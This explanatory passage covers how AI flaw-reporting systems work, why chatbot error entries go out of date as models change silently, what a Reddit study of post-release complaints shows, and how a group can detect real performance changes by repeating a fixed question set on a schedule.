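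In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use for aggregated individual reporting on AI. FLARE-AI existed as a public demonstration. Organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face helped develop it, and several of the organisations involved had committed to connecting with its routing system. Connecting makes it easier for them to receive reports but doesn't oblige them to fix the flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have their own reporting forms. Of the four company forms that Longpre and colleagues compared, only Anthropic's accepted anonymous reports.

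Some testers have reason to want anonymity, though a bookkeeper who uploads ordinary bills has much less to fear than someone who deliberately tries to break a company's rules. A legal safe harbour protects people from legal action if they test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Longpre and colleagues consider this protection essential for security researchers, but a reporting form can't provide it. American copyright law, for instance, has only limited exemptions for research on protected systems. Even the wording of a form can worry people. Someone consulted about FLARE-AI objected that the label "policy violations" sounded as if the reporter were admitting wrongdoing, so the team changed it to "potential policy violations".

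### Why does an entry go out of date?

If the company corrects the Scottish rates, the charity's warning becomes wrong. Other entries go out of date even if nobody has reported a fault. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 35 model releases by six companies between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Anthropic's closest releases were 55 days apart, and OpenAI once released two models within three days. An entry for a popular chatbot may therefore need retesting within two months.

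A new model can be worse at a particular task, as Bellingcat found when GPT-5 did worse than an older model at locating holiday photos. Such changes are harder to notice when the model's name stays the same, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. Google also kept the name Gemini 2.5 Pro when it replaced the underlying version on 6 May 2025, six weeks after launch. One Reddit user judged the replacement worse at everything except coding.

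Companies also change other parts of the product, such as memory features, safety rules and usage limits, and any of these changes can affect what a user gets from the same model. A product may also send a request to a different model from the one the user picked, which one ChatGPT user believed was happening after the release of GPT-5.1. The systems that run a model can also develop faults. Anthropic's status page recorded a performance fault in Claude Opus 4.1 from 28 to 31 August 2025. An entry may be wrong during such a fault and right again a few days later.

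These changes also make old findings hard to confirm. Users often can't see which version of the model they are using, and once the company fixes an error, outsiders may be unable to reproduce it. Without a dated record of the prompt and the answer, a reader can't tell whether the error was fixed or the report was mistaken.

### Is the model worse, or are users disappointed?

Complaints are often the first sign of a change, but people complain about many things besides wrong answers. Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities and used language models to label each post by AI product, sentiment (positive or negative) and topic. In a sample of 150 posts, the sentiment labels matched the majority view of three people 82% of the time. They then compared posts from equal periods before and after each release.

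The last column of the table is an inference about what repeated testing with the same tasks could have detected.

| Release | Change in share of negative posts | Main complaints | What repeated tests could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.6 points (may be chance) | Voice and video features from the launch demonstration were missing | Nothing, because missing features don't make existing answers worse |
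| DeepSeek R1 | +16.0 points | Errors and downtime as demand surged | Failed requests, if testers record them separately from wrong answers |
| GPT-5 | +10.3 points | Loss of GPT-4o's familiar manner, and disrupted writing and coding | Worse results on those tasks, but not the loss of a familiar manner |
| Claude 4.1 | +6.4 points | Worse performance, and new usage limits | The performance fault, if a test ran while it was active |

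These shifts go beyond the longer trend. The negative share of posts about OpenAI's models was rising by about 0.12 points a week, which would account for less than one point of the 10.3-point jump after GPT-5. But complaints can jump sharply for reasons other than wrong answers. GPT-5 replaced a model that some users thought of as a companion, and they could miss it even if the new one made fewer mistakes.

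Complaints about Claude 4.1 show how two causes can be confused. Posts about declining performance rose by 6.8 points, and the fault on Anthropic's status page falls within the period studied. Anthropic also announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before the release and introduced them about three weeks after it. Before the release, users' complaints about the limits were about price. Afterwards, users complained that Claude cut them off mid-task, and the analysis counted some of those posts as complaints about inconsistent behaviour. Someone who saw only the category totals could mistake a change in the limits for a change in the model.

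Some users insisted that Claude's answers were still bad after Anthropic had marked the fault as resolved. Their posts record impressions rather than measured performance, so they can't show whether these users were right. Others had expected a decline from the start. One predicted that Anthropic would quietly make the new model worse and urged people to save screenshots of its work as proof.

Saving early results is a good idea, but a fair comparison needs the failures as well, and people tend to save the impressive answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its users save only correct answers. If they repeat those prompts a month later, and each answer again has an 80% chance of being right, the model's accuracy will appear to have fallen from 100% to about 80%, although nothing has changed.

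### How can a group detect a change?

A group can check for a real decline by repeating the same tasks on a schedule and deciding in advance what result would count as a change. In an invented example, housing advisers keep a private set of 60 questions with settled answers. Every Monday, they ask each question in a new conversation with memory switched off. They log the date, the model and version shown, the subscription and the settings. Over the first four weeks, the chatbot gets 24 of 240 answers wrong, or 10%.

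The score will vary from week to week by chance. If the failure rate stays at 10%, the advisers will see 12 or more wrong answers in about 1.5% of weeks. If they announced a change every time, they would have about a 53% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. So if 12 or more answers are wrong on Monday, they repeat all 60 questions on Tuesday, and they announce a change only if 12 or more are wrong again. This reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1% a year.

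| True failure rate | Chance of 12 or more wrong on Monday | Chance of an alarm that week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 14% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 55% | 30% |
| 30% | 97% | 94% |

The calculation treats the questions as equally hard. In practice, a chatbot gets some right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, so the total varies less and false alarms are rarer.

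If the failure rate triples, the advisers will almost certainly notice in the first week. If it doubles, they have about a three in four chance of noticing within four weeks. They can miss smaller changes for much longer. Suppose a fault sends one request in ten to a server that gets half its answers wrong. The overall failure rate rises from 10% to 14%, and the advisers have only an even chance of detecting the change within ten months. Asking more questions or pooling results with other groups that use the same set would help them detect such changes sooner.

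They could also miss a short fault. According to Anthropic's status page, the Claude fault lasted from a Thursday to a Sunday, so a test every Monday would have missed it. Asking ten of the questions each day from Monday to Saturday would take no more work, and 30 of them would have been asked during the fault. With so few questions, though, the test would reveal only a severe fault.

The choice of questions and the marking need care too. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found differences in behaviour between ChatGPT versions in 2023, but a change in behaviour isn't always a loss of ability. If the right answer to every question is "yes", a model that could never work out the answers will still fall from 100% to zero when its default answer changes from "yes" to "no". An automatic check may also reject correct code because a new version puts an explanation around it. The advisers should therefore include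 questions with different right answers and read a sample of the new failures. They could also run the set on a downloaded model that they keep unchanged. If that model's score drops in the same week, the marking has probably changed.

The set also needs tasks that the chatbot has been failing, so that the advisers notice if a new version can do them.

A total can hide a change when answers to one kind of question get worse and answers to another get better, so the advisers also compare the answers question by question. Suppose 14 answers are wrong on Monday and 13 on Tuesday. Nine questions that the chatbot answered correctly in each of the first four weeks are wrong on both days, and seven of the nine are about deposits. The advisers immediately change the map's advice on deposits to "check every time" and add the date. Then they test the pattern on new deposit questions and report the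 results to the company. They keep the earlier results in case the company reverses an update and the old entry becomes correct again. Before they remove the warning, they test deposits again with as many questions as a new entry requires.
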